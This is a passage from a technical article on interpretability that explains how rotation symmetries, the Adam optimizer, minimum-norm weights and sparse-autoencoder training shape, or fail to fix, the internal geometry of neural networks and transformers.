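The whole model must use the same rotation R. Each layer adds its output to the stream, and Rx + Rf(x) equals R(x + f(x)) only because both terms use the same rotation. Van Nierop shows that each layer could have its own rotation if the architecture had an extra matrix on the skip connection, but standard transformers have no such matrix. *ARO* (Gong, Zazo and colleagues, 2026) uses the shared rotation to design training algorithms that treat several layers jointly.

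So far R could be any invertible matrix, but normalisation narrows it to a rotation or reflection. Before each read, the model rescales the stream to a standard size. RMSNorm, the simpler of the two common methods, divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates. Rotations and reflections preserve length, so applying them before or after dividing gives the same result, but with a stretch in one direction the order would matter.

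After normalizing, RMSNorm usually multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain, and this step does not commute with a rotation. We can fold the gains into the next matrix W by replacing W with WG, where G is the diagonal matrix of gains, and setting all the gains to 1. The function stays the same, and the remaining normalization commutes with R.

LayerNorm, which GPT-2 uses, also subtracts the average of the coordinates. A rotation generally changes that average unless it leaves the vector (1, 1, …, 1) in place, so Van Nierop allows only rotations that fix this vector. For GPT-2 small, these rotations have 767 × 766 / 2 = 293,761 dimensions, which brings the total to 1,473,409, or 1.3% of the parameters. Alternatively, we can build the subtraction into every matrix that writes to the stream. The coordinates then always average zero, so LayerNorm's subtraction step can be dropped and any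 rotation is allowed. This doesn't change the network's output, because LayerNorm would have removed the average before any layer used it.

In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tested the symmetry on a 200-million-parameter model with a version of RMSNorm that has a single gain. They rotated all the matrices at random and measured the loss again. The loss rose slightly on average because of rounding error, but by much less than the usual difference between two training runs.

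The rotation doesn't change the activations of the MLP's hidden neurons, because it cancels in the MLP's input matrix, before the nonlinearity. Rotating the hidden layer itself fails for the same reason it did in the XOR network. Newer models often use a gated MLP, which applies a nonlinear function to one hidden vector and multiplies the result, entry by entry, by a second one. Bento and Seabra note that neither step commutes with a rotation. Engineers who rotate the hidden vector to make it easier to store in fewer bits must therefore add a multiplication that runs whenever the model does.

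The neurons can therefore be reordered and, in some designs, rescaled, but not otherwise mixed without changing the model's output. ReLU allows rescaling by positive factors, GPT-2's smoother nonlinearity doesn't, and a gated MLP allows it on the branch without the nonlinearity. In any given model, "neuron 300 in layer 5" refers to a definite function of the input, while "coordinate 300 of the residual stream" depends on a choice of coordinates that the rest of the weights can compensate for.

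A space without special axes can still have special directions. Each token's unembedding vector is one, because it rotates with everything else under R and so keeps the same relation to the stream. Guda (2026) studied 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* and found that variation in the stream is organised around the unembedding vector of the token the model is about to predict. Such a direction usually combines many coordinates, and researchers can look for it in any axes.

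### Why trained models have special axes anyway

Tim Dettmers found that a few residual stream coordinates in large transformers take values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage and colleagues saw the same in their 200-million-parameter model, where 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer exceeded a threshold of 6 at some point. If the coordinates were arbitrary, a large feature should instead be spread thinly over all of them.

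To measure this without a threshold, they used kurtosis, which describes how heavy a distribution's tails are. If every feature points in a random direction, the coordinates of an activation vector should look like draws from a normal distribution, whose kurtosis is 3. The model's kurtosis was far above 3, but fell to almost exactly 3 when they measured the same activations along randomly rotated axes. High kurtosis shows that the axes are special, but a kurtosis of 3 doesn't prove that they are arbitrary, since normally distributed features would also produce it.

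The finished model works equally well after a rotation, so something other than its computation must break the symmetry. Elhage and colleagues replaced LayerNorm with their rotation-neutral RMSNorm, and the outliers remained. They then trained models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers, and these trained as well as the original. When all the layers shared one rotation, the outliers appeared in the coordinates the layers computed in, not in those of the stream. When every read and write had a different rotation, the outliers almost disappeared. Rounding error was an unlikely cause, because if it were responsible, making the model work in several unrelated sets of axes should have hurt its performance. That left Adam, the algorithm used to train the model, as the most likely cause, though they did not claim to have proved it.

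Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes the weights in proportion to the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so it takes the same step whichever axes we use. Adam's step depends on the axes, even though the loss does not. Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. On the first step, this leaves only the sign of each weight's gradient. Suppose the gradient for two weights is (3, 4). Adam moves both weights by the same amount, along (−1, −1). If we rotate the axes so that the same gradient becomes (5, 0), Adam moves along (−1, 0), which is (−0.6, −0.8) in the original axes.

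Two experiments in 2024 supported the suspicion. Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, trained a 12-million-parameter model on children's stories, once with Adam and once with SGD. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) passed 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with SGD, which needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, trained GPT-2 models and measured a kurtosis of 140 with Adam, 70 with RMSProp (which, like Adam, rescales each weight's step) and about 3 with SGD.

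Their SGD model also predicted text worse than the others, so the comparison alone could mean that outliers come with better training. Kaul and colleagues addressed this with OrthoAdam, a version of Adam that rotates the gradients by fixed random matrices, computes Adam's step in the rotated coordinates, and rotates the step back. The outliers vanished with no loss of performance, so the model doesn't need them. This is the best evidence of the set because only the axes differ from ordinary Adam. *S2D*, a 2026 method for making models easier to compress, builds on the same conclusion. It treats the extreme size of the outliers as an accident of training, while allowing that the directions involved carry meaning.

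However, Adam's performance depends on the choice of rotation. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues, 2024) found that Adam trains transformers worse after a random rotation of the whole parameter space, although some structured rotations did no harm or even helped. Gong and colleagues chose rotations during training based on the gradients, and needed about a quarter less training than with standard AdamW (a common variant of Adam) to reach the same results.

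The axes affect more than a few oversized coordinates. In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Singh (2026) trained pairs of twin transformers to add numbers modulo 47. The twins differed only by a rotation of the queries and keys inside each head, so they started out computing exactly the same function, and they saw the same data in the same order. To control for rounding error, Singh also trained pairs that differed only by a perturbation of about one part in ten million.

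With SGD, the rotated twins stayed as close together as the control pairs. With Adam, they computed different functions after one step, and their outputs differed about 10,000 times as much as those of the control pairs. By the end of training, their products WqᵀWk differed by 56% relative to the size of the matrices. Muon, a newer algorithm that works on each weight matrix as a whole, passed the test because its rotated twins drifted apart only late in training, as did its control pairs. Studying the product WqᵀWk instead of the separate matrices removes the arbitrary axes from the description of a trained head, but if the head was trained with Adam, those axes helped determine which product it learned.

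*Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) compared the small model Pythia-160M with 12 others, including a second copy trained from a different random seed. For each coordinate in one model, the researchers found the most correlated coordinate in the other, then measured the correlation on held-out sentences. It averaged 0.27 in the native axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The native axes had the higher correlation in all 12 pairs, so the difference is real, though small. The best rotation found did better than the native axes. The paper calls the axes "partially canonical" and reports the same pattern when coordinates are matched to human brain responses and to linguistic features.

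### Nine training runs of Pythia-70m

If the coordinates of the residual stream are mostly arbitrary, two training runs of the same architecture should end up with different coordinates. A tool built for the first model should fail on the second until someone finds the rotation between them. McCann tested this in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (May 2026) on nine published training runs of Pythia-70m, a language model with six layers and a residual stream of width 512.

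McCann trained a sparse autoencoder on the first model and applied it to the activations of the other eight. A sparse autoencoder rewrites activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder determines which dictionary entries, called features, are active on a given token and how strongly, and its decoder adds up their directions. McCann also computed, for each pair of models at each of seven points along the stream, the rotation that best aligned their activations on the same tokens, and repeated the test on the rotated activations.

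| Measurement (range over the seven points) | Before rotation | After rotation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of variance the autoencoder reconstructs | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Average correlation between a feature's activity in the two models | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.25 to 0.44 |
| Features with a correlation above 0.5 | 0% to 8% | 15% to 51% |

A reconstruction score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation, and a negative score is worse. Without the rotation, the dictionary was useless from the third layer onwards. Rotating between steps 3,000 and 143,000 of a single training run also helped, raising the score at one layer from −0.86 to 0.73.

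McCann concludes that the models compute the same function in axes that differ by a uniformly random rotation. The first half of the table seems to support this, but reconstruction is an easy test to pass. In a smaller transformer that McCann trained to check brackets, the autoencoder reconstructed 94% to 98% of the variance of random noise when the noise had the same mean and covariance as the real activations. A rotation that only aligned the directions of greatest variance could therefore restore most of the score without matching any features.

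Feature activity is a harder test, and its recovery is only partial. A correlation of 0.44 means that a feature's activity in one model accounts for about 19% of the variance in the other, and 0.25 for about 6%. If the second model were an exact rotated copy of the first, the correlation would be 1. McCann used the same sparse autoencoder on both models, so the shortfall can't come from the differences that can arise between autoencoders trained separately on one network. Part of the shortfall may come from the encoder's thresholds, since a small error in the rotated activations can switch a feature on or off. The rest would have to be a difference between the models that no rotation removes.

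The bracket model gives more direct evidence of such a difference. McCann trained five versions with identical, frozen input and output weights, then tried to match their other weights by reordering heads and neurons, rescaling neurons, and rotating the coordinates inside the heads and of the stream. The weights still didn't match. The search may have missed a match, since inside the heads it tried only rotations and not other invertible matrices. But McCann also measured how much the loss rises when each of ten components, such as a head, is knocked out. These increases don't depend on the choice of axes, yet their correlation between versions was only 0.52 to 0.69. This suggests that the versions divide the computation differently among their components, although ten components is a small sample.

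The evidence that the rotation is *uniformly random* is also weaker than it looks. McCann showed that the fitted rotations match random ones in their distance from the identity and in the distribution of their eigenvalues, and that they are not close to a reordering of the coordinates. Rotations with a slight preference for the native axes could pass all three checks, and de Varda and colleagues found such a preference between two training runs of Pythia-160M.

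One of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with a random rotation. The decoder directions of autoencoders trained separately on different models matched closely *without* any rotation, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.93. In 512 dimensions, the best match for a given direction among some 4,000 random ones would have a similarity below 0.2. The autoencoders may all have started from the same random values and barely changed during training, which is plausible because training used only 65,536 tokens. McCann describes no control for this, and no test of the fitted rotations on held-out data. Overfitting is probably a minor worry, since each rotation has about 131,000 free parameters and was fitted to over 33 million activation values, but McCann could easily have checked on fresh text.

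An exact symmetry of the residual stream uses one rotation for the whole model, whereas McCann fitted a new one at each point. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, gives a reason to think this difference matters. Oskin used the unembeddings to align two models of GPT-2 small's size that were trained from different seeds. Their internal directions for the same concepts were still about 90 degrees apart, no closer than unrelated directions would be. If one model had been a rotated copy of the other, aligning the unembeddings would have aligned these directions too. A stricter version of McCann's test would fit the rotation at one layer and apply it unchanged at all the others.

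## One function computed with different internal geometries

Describing a layer's responses only by the distances and angles between them avoids the ambiguity of a rotated residual stream, because a rotation preserves both. But some changes to the weights alter these distances and angles without changing the function the network computes.

The simplest case is the two-layer linear network W2W1x, which computes the same function if we replace W1 with QW1 and W2 with W2Q⁻¹, for any invertible matrix Q. Suppose two inputs produce the hidden responses (1, 1) and (1, −1), and W2 adds the two coordinates, so the outputs are 2 and 0. The responses have a cosine similarity of 0. Now let Q = diag(10, 1). The responses become (10, 1) and (10, −1), and their cosine similarity rises to 99/101, or about 0.98. The new readout weights are 0.1 and 1, so the outputs are still 2 and 0. If we looked only at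 the hidden layer, we would call the two inputs unrelated in the first network and nearly identical in the second.

### The similarity matrix

Researchers often summarise a layer's geometry in a similarity matrix. They record the layer's response to each of a set of probe inputs and tabulate the inner products between all pairs of responses. If the responses are the columns of a matrix H, the similarity matrix is HᵀH. Rotating or reflecting the responses, or reordering the neurons, leaves this matrix unchanged, because (RH)ᵀRH = HᵀH for any such transformation R. Conversely, two equally wide layers have the same similarity matrix only if a rotation or reflection maps one layer's responses to the other's, as Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026) point out in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*. Stretching one axis, as Q did above, changes the matrix.

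Representational similarity analysis, which Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced in neuroscience in 2008, compares two systems by correlating the entries above the diagonals of their similarity matrices. It doesn't require matching individual neurons, so it can compare a brain region with an artificial network. Machine learning researchers often use a related score, centered kernel alignment (CKA). *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) notes that these measures can disagree about which systems are alike. More basically, they all start from a similarity matrix that the network's function may not determine.

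### Four classes of linear solution

Braun and colleagues worked out exactly how much freedom a two-layer linear network has. They divided all weights that minimise training error into four classes, according to what else the weights minimise. "Size" in this table means the sum of squared entries.

| Class | What the weights also minimise | Similarity matrix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General linear solutions | nothing | almost arbitrary |
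| Least-squares solutions | size of the product W2W1 | almost arbitrary |
| Minimum representation-norm solutions | size of the hidden responses plus size of W2 | unique |
| Minimum weight-norm solutions | size of W1 plus size of W2 | unique |

Least-squares solutions leave Q unrestricted because they minimise the size of the product W2W1, in which Q cancels. The two minimum-norm classes penalise each layer separately, so larger hidden responses and larger readout weights both increase the penalty.

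Any matrix splits into a rotation, a stretch along the axes and another rotation, so we can write the least-squares map as USVᵀ, with the stretch factors in S. The minimum weight-norm solutions are then W1 = R√S Vᵀ and W2 = U√S Rᵀ, where R is an arbitrary rotation. Each layer stretches by the square root of the factors in S. With the inputs as the columns of X, the similarity matrix is XᵀVSVᵀX, which doesn't depend on R.

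The two minimum-norm classes generally have different similarity matrices, so two networks that compute the same function can score below 1 if they come from different classes. The classes coincide if the input coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

To show how loose the other two classes are, Braun and colleagues took a task that assigns items to places in a hierarchy and found optimal weights that make the hidden responses form the shape of an elephant. They also took a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons, trained to classify handwritten digits, and adjusted its weights until its activations on 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants. Its predicted label for every training image stayed the same. Keeping those labels is a weaker constraint than keeping the function, since the network's scores and its labels for new images could change. But Braun and colleagues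 also distorted the similarity matrix with changes that preserve the function exactly.

Networks with the same internal geometry can also compute different functions. When we turned the XOR network into an OR network by changing one outgoing weight, its hidden layer and similarity matrix stayed the same. In Braun and colleagues' simulations, how well one network's hidden layer could linearly predict another's depended mostly on the classes of the two solutions, and much less on whether the networks computed the same function.

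### Noise in the inputs and noise in the weights

Braun and colleagues asked why separately trained networks, and even brains, often have similar representations if function doesn't determine geometry. They looked for a practical advantage that would favour particular geometries.

Good performance on new data doesn't favour any particular internal geometry. Among the weights that solve the training task, those with the lowest error on a second dataset still allow almost arbitrary similarity matrices. Robustness to input noise doesn't favour one either. Adding random noise with variance σ² to every input coordinate raises the expected loss by σ²/2 times the squared Frobenius norm of W2W1. Q cancels in W2W1, so every least-squares solution is equally robust to this noise.

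Noise in the weights, by contrast, is multiplied by other parts of the network. The hidden activations multiply noise in the readout weights, and the readout weights multiply noise in the first layer. If the noise is suitably scaled, it raises the expected loss by a constant plus an amount proportional to the sum of the sizes of the hidden responses and W2. In the opening example, this sum is 4 + 2 = 6 before the stretch and about 202 + 1 = 203 after it, though the outputs are identical. Only minimum representation-norm solutions minimise this sum, and they all share one similarity matrix.

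Tests on ReLU networks trained on handwritten digits gave similar results. Braun and colleagues rescaled neurons, duplicated them, or added idle ones, without changing the function. When they added noise to the weights, these altered networks lost accuracy faster than the originals. Among the altered networks, those with duplicated neurons lost accuracy most slowly, since the noise in the copies partly averages out.

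This could explain why noisy biological circuits would converge on similar geometries. The explanation applies to artificial networks only if their training also rewards robustness to weight noise.

### Adding, duplicating and scaling neurons

Only a linear network allows its hidden axes to be stretched and mixed freely. A ReLU layer with a fixed set of neurons allows only reordering and positive rescaling, but adding neurons restores much of the freedom. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues analyze this for networks with one hidden layer in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, a follow-up to the linear study.

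The researchers first trained 1,000 networks, each with two hidden ReLU neurons, on XOR with inputs of −1 and 1. The networks started from random weights, and 296 reached a near-zero loss. After removing differences in neuron order and scale, the researchers found that these 296 fell into six clusters of 25 to 88 networks each. The researchers don't claim that other training methods would find only these six. In three of the clusters, the output depends only on the sum of the inputs, and in the other three only on the difference. Simplified versions of all six solutions give exactly the same outputs on the four XOR inputs but different outputs elsewhere.

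Both XOR networks from the first section appear among the six, apart from a change of units. Here is a third, which we can compare with the original:

- k1 = ReLU(x2 − x1 + 1)
- k2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
- y = 1 − k1 + 2k2

Call this the difference network, and the original the sum network. Their similarity matrices have almost nothing in common:

| Pair of inputs | Sum network | Difference network | Sum network with an idle copy of 3k1 |
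| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 | 2 | 18 |
| (0, 0) and (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0) and (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| (0, 1) and (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) and (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| (1, 0) and (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The similarity matrices of the sum and difference networks have a correlation of −0.03. The last column shows the sum network with an added third neuron that computes 3k1 and has an outgoing weight of 0. The network's output stays the same for every input, but its similarity matrix now has a correlation of 0.99 with the difference network's and only 0.08 with its original matrix.

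This works because the similarity matrix is a sum of separate contributions, one per neuron. If v lists a neuron's activations on the probe inputs, the neuron contributes vvᵀ. Theiss and colleagues call v a feature, and they proved that all the function-preserving changes they consider affect the hidden layer through three operations and their inverses:

- adding a feature, through a neuron with an outgoing weight of 0 or a group of neurons whose effects cancel
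- duplicating a feature and splitting its outgoing weight among the copies
- scaling a feature and dividing its outgoing weight by the same factor

For ReLU networks, this divides the similarity matrix into an essential and an auxiliary part. Every equivalent network needs at least one neuron for each bend in the function, though the neuron can be active on either side of the bend. These neurons make up the essential part. The auxiliary part comes from neurons that leave no bend in the function, such as the idle copy of 3k1. Scaling can give every term in either part any positive weight.

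### How far the geometry can move

Wider networks have room for more auxiliary features. Theiss and colleagues fixed a function and a reference similarity matrix, which can come from another network or from brain recordings. They then asked how high or low the correlation could go between the reference and the similarity matrix of a network computing that function. The range of possible correlations grows with every added neuron until it reaches a limit, which is the same for every function and depends only on the activation function, the probe inputs and the reference.

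The strongest result applies to P probe inputs that are affinely independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others with weights that add up to 1. For ReLU and similar activation functions, every function the network can compute is compatible with correlations arbitrarily close to 1 and to −1 with any reference matrix. (The reference's off-diagonal entries must not all be equal, or the correlation is undefined.) This takes at most P(P − 1)/2 − 1 neurons beyond the minimum needed to compute the function, which is 44 extra neurons for 10 inputs.

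This number comes from the proof, which adds a neuron for every pair of inputs except one. If the inputs are affinely independent, we can choose a ReLU neuron's weights and bias to produce any list of non-negative activations on them. So a neuron can respond equally to two chosen inputs and to no others, which raises the similarity of that pair alone. There are P(P − 1)/2 pairs, and one of them needs no neuron because adding a constant to every off-diagonal entry of the similarity matrix doesn't change the correlation. The original neurons must stay, but we can scale their activations down until they hardly affect the matrix, so the correlation can get arbitrarily close to 1 but may not reach it.

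Affine independence requires at least P − 1 input dimensions, so a few large images can easily satisfy it, but the four XOR inputs, which lie in a plane, cannot. The XOR example relied on a separate theorem, for references that come from a network with the same activation function. Theiss and colleagues also give a case where the result fails. The probe inputs are the numbers −1, 0 and 1, and in the reference, −1 and 1 resemble each other but not 0. A ReLU neuron that is active at both −1 and 1 is also active at 0, where its activation is the average of the other two. So no ReLU network, whatever its width or function, can have a positive correlation with this reference.

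The number of neurons guaranteed to be enough also grows quickly with the number of inputs. For 100 inputs it is 4,949, although fewer may be enough for a particular reference. The theorem is about which networks exist, so it doesn't show that training produces them.

Still, the result weakens one popular explanation for why different networks learn similar representations. Cao and Yamins argued that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so the networks that solve them must converge. Theiss and colleagues reply that networks need not converge if they grow along with their tasks, because the extra neurons add geometric freedom.

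The geometry of a single, fully known network is still unambiguous. We can use the weights to calculate its similarity matrix and see that the copy of 3k1 is idle, which a neuroscientist can't tell from recordings of the three neurons' activity alone.

### Choosing the smallest weights

Both papers also restore a unique geometry by considering only the smallest weights that compute the function. For ReLU networks, Theiss and colleagues measure size by adding up the squares of all the weights and hidden biases. In the sum network, this total is 10. Rescaling each neuron until its incoming and outgoing weights have equal norms lowers it to 9.76, the minimum for this function. The idle copy of 3k1 would add 27, so minimising the total removes it.

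More generally, if the essential neurons can produce the whole function alone, minimising the total eliminates the auxiliary part of the similarity matrix and makes each essential feature's weight in the matrix proportional to the size of the bend it produces. A further condition on the weights guarantees that the matrix is unique and stays the same however many neurons we add. All six XOR solutions meet these conditions, so each of their functions has a single minimum-norm geometry.

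Other functions have several. The tent function rises from 0 at x = −1 to 1 at x = 0 and falls back to 0 at x = 1. It has two equally small constructions:

- ReLU(x + 1) − 2 ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1)
- ReLU(1 − x) − 2 ReLU(−x) + ReLU(−x − 1)

At x = 2, all three neurons are active in the first version and none are active in the second, so the similarity matrices differ. With six or more neurons, mixing the two versions gives a continuous range of matrices, all with the same minimum total.

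An example from Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth has the same problem. Four ReLU neurons respond to points in a plane, with unit weight vectors spaced 90 degrees apart, and a linear readout recovers each point exactly. If we rotate all four weight vectors by an angle φ and adjust the readout to match, the network still computes the same function. But the inner product between the four neurons' responses to (1, 0) and their responses to (0, 1) is sin φ cos φ, which rises from 0 at φ = 0 to 0.5 at φ = 45 degrees.

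The squared weights add up to 8 at every angle φ, which is the minimum for any ReLU network with one hidden layer that computes this function. To reproduce every point, the outgoing weight vectors aj and incoming weight vectors wj must satisfy Σ aj·wj = 4, and the sum of squares is at least twice that. Minimising the sum of squares therefore places no constraint on φ. This doesn't contradict the uniqueness theorem, which doesn't apply because the function has no bends and so the network has no essential neurons.

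Theiss and colleagues' results also cover only networks with one hidden layer, and they don't claim to include every set of weights that computes a given function. The finding that geometry varies would still hold if some were missing, because including them could only add to the variation. Uniqueness would fail, however, if a missing network had equally small weights and a different geometry.

### Does training find the smallest weights?

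The theory so far does not imply that trained networks have minimum-norm weights. For linear networks, the imbalance between layers, W2ᵀW2 − W1W1ᵀ, measures one aspect of how far the weights are from minimum norm. The minimum-norm weights that compute a given function have zero imbalance.

Ziyin and Chuang (2025) recall in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* that training with infinitely small steps never changes the imbalance. A network that starts out unbalanced therefore stays that way, while one that starts from very small weights stays nearly balanced. According to *Learning Dynamics of Deep Linear Networks Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2025), small steps roughly preserve the imbalance between layers, but steps large enough to make the weights oscillate around a minimum drive it to zero.

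Ordinary settings seem to fall somewhere in between. In experiments with unbalanced linear networks, *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) found that the imbalance shrank relative to the weights but never came close to the level of a balanced initialization. This relative decline occurred mostly because the weights grew, while the imbalance itself shrank little.

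Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, pushes more directly towards the minimum. *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) explains that weight decay balances adjacent linear layers in the long run.

But the noise in SGD, which acts roughly like a penalty on large gradients, can favour a different geometry. Ziyin and Chuang explain a theorem from *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025) about deep linear networks placed between fixed, invertible layers. If the noise in the training labels is independent of the inputs, minimising this penalty gives every hidden layer the same geometry, up to rotation and overall scale, even across two networks with different depths and differently encoded inputs. If weight decay replaces the gradient penalty, the geometry depends on how the inputs are encoded, and the two networks no longer match. Real models are far from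 the theorem's perfect alignment, with CKA scores of around 0.2 out of 1.

The best evidence from practical nonlinear networks is indirect. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, trained ResNets from initial weights of different sizes. With SGD at a low learning rate, larger initial weights led to larger final weights. Test accuracy ranged from 85.0% down to 58.6%, although every setting fitted more than 99.5% of the training data. Training for 5,000 epochs (passes through the data) instead of 300 made almost no difference. Adam and two related methods brought the weights to similar final sizes whatever their initial size, and reduced the spread in accuracy to between 4.0 and 4.7 percentage points. Well-tuned SGD with weight decay eliminated the spread.

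So the weights of at least some trained networks are much larger than they need to be to do the same job, and their size depends heavily on the training recipe. Even networks that reach the same final weight size from different initial scales may not have minimum-norm weights, since that size need not be the smallest possible. Das and colleagues measured accuracy and weight size, but not similarity matrices.

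Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth tracked similarity matrices in small networks trained to reproduce their inputs, using SGD with weight decay on data distributed equally in all directions. The matrix kept drifting without settling on one value of φ. Having many neurons should make the drift negligible, because when neurons are evenly spread, the possible variation shrinks roughly as the inverse square of their number. But in some runs, noisy training lined up 15 neurons along only four directions, and the drift continued. A penalty on activity had a similar effect, silencing all but four neurons.

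They then trained 1,000 networks on rotated copies of a single handwritten Japanese character. Among networks with 15 active neurons, the similarity between a network's responses to two copies 25 degrees apart correlated with the absolute value of its φ (0.76), while its reconstruction error was almost uncorrelated with it (0.03). CKA scores between pairs of networks fell steadily as the difference in φ grew (a correlation of −0.91), even though the networks did their task equally well.

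## Sparse autoencoders that disagree about the same activations

McCann applied one sparse autoencoder to nine networks. The reverse experiment is to train several autoencoders on one network, with the same data and settings but different random starting values, or seeds. Because the network's weights, activations and layer geometry stay fixed, any disagreement between the autoencoders must come from how they choose directions to describe the activations.

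### How sparsity selects axes

For an activation vector h, a sparse autoencoder computes

z = σ(Eh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

The vector z lists how strongly each feature is active. The nonlinearity σ keeps its entries from going negative and sets most of them to 0. Each column of the decoder matrix D is one feature's direction, and ĥ is the reconstruction of h. Training adjusts the matrices E and D and the biases b and c to minimise the average of

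‖h − ĥ‖² + α · S(z)

where S(z) is a penalty on the code z, and α sets how much it counts. In the standard variant, σ is ReLU and S(z) is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of z's entries. TopK autoencoders need no penalty, because σ keeps only the k largest entries and sets the rest to 0. Most recipes also fix the length of each column of D at 1. Otherwise training could shrink the L1 penalty at no cost by making z ten times smaller and D ten times larger.

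Reconstruction error alone can't determine the feature directions. Suppose the activations in some plane always lie along one of two perpendicular axes, such as the point (1, 0). Two features along those axes give this point the code (1, 0), which has an L1 norm of 1. If we turn both features by 45 degrees, they reconstruct the point equally well, but the code becomes (0.707, 0.707) and its L1 norm rises to 1.414. The L1 penalty therefore favours the original axes. A penalty on the sum of squares would not, because that sum is 1 in both cases.

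This depends on the data. Suppose instead that the activations lie evenly around a circle, and that four features point up, down, left and right. The average L1 norm is then 4/π, or about 1.27, and rotating all four features together doesn't change it, so the penalty no longer determines the axes.

Under stricter conditions, sparsity provably determines a whole dictionary, up to the order and scale of its directions. Without noise, it is enough that:

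- every activation is a combination of at most k directions
- any 2k of the directions are linearly independent
- the data contain enough varied examples of every set of k directions

If two different codes with k entries each gave the same activation, subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most 2k directions that adds up to zero. The second condition rules this out, so each activation has only one code. The examples that use the same k directions fill a k-dimensional subspace, and the intersections of these subspaces identify the individual directions.

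This argument fails for a dense block of features in a few dimensions. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so if several features in the plane can be active at once, one activation can have many equally sparse codes. For example, (1, 1) is the sum of the unit vectors at 0 and 90 degrees, and also 0.73 times the sum of the unit vectors at 30 and 60 degrees. The data may then determine the plane without determining the features in it.

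### Matching one dictionary to another

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features each on the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M. Both processed the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Because features have no natural order, Paulo and Belrose matched them across the two autoencoders with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared only if both runs gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

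A similarity of 0.7 allows an angle of up to 45.6 degrees, so two "shared" features can point in noticeably different directions. But in 768 dimensions, such a match is very unlikely to occur by chance.

By this rule, the two autoencoders shared only 42% of their features. With nine seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical autoencoder had no match in any of the other eight. On Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of 131,000 features, two seeds shared 30%. Dictionary size may account for some of that lower overlap, since larger dictionaries also overlapped less when Paulo and Belrose varied dictionary size on Pythia. Allowing more active features also lowered the overlap, while longer training raised it.

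Some of the unmatched features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description could predict quite accurately where the feature was active. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary, with a similarity of only 0.10, responded to short fragments inside longer words.

Paulo and Belrose also found that autoencoders with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK ones, even at the same sparsity. Earlier studies of smaller L1 dictionaries had reported that more than 90% of features were shared.

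### Which features come back

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often each feature recurs across runs, rather than asking a yes-or-no question about a pair of dictionaries. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7. For each feature in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to that feature's. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

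The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the runs. That does not contradict the 42% for Pythia, since this rule ignores the encoder and the model, layer and dictionary size all differ. The researchers then compared several kinds of autoencoder on the same GPT-2 layer:

| Autoencoder | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
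| L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| L1 | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

At a similar number of active features, L1 autoencoders are far more stable than TopK autoencoders and reconstruct the activations less well. But the L1 autoencoder with 91 active features, almost three times as many as the TopK one with 32, explains nearly as much variance and still has about a ninth as many unstable features.

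The 45-degree example suggests one reason for the difference. The L1 penalty is larger for the code (0.707, 0.707) than for (1, 0), whereas a TopK autoencoder that allows two active features has the same loss for both. In a real dictionary, the second active feature takes a slot that another feature could have used, but that matters less as k grows. This would fit the rise in unstable TopK features from 5.3% to 11.8%.

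Longer training doesn't remove the problem. In the main TopK setting, the unstable share levelled off at around 8% after 10 billion tokens. Paulo and Belrose attribute the instability to the loss having many local minima, so different seeds can end up in different ones. Gerasimov and colleagues describe more specifically how these minima differ.

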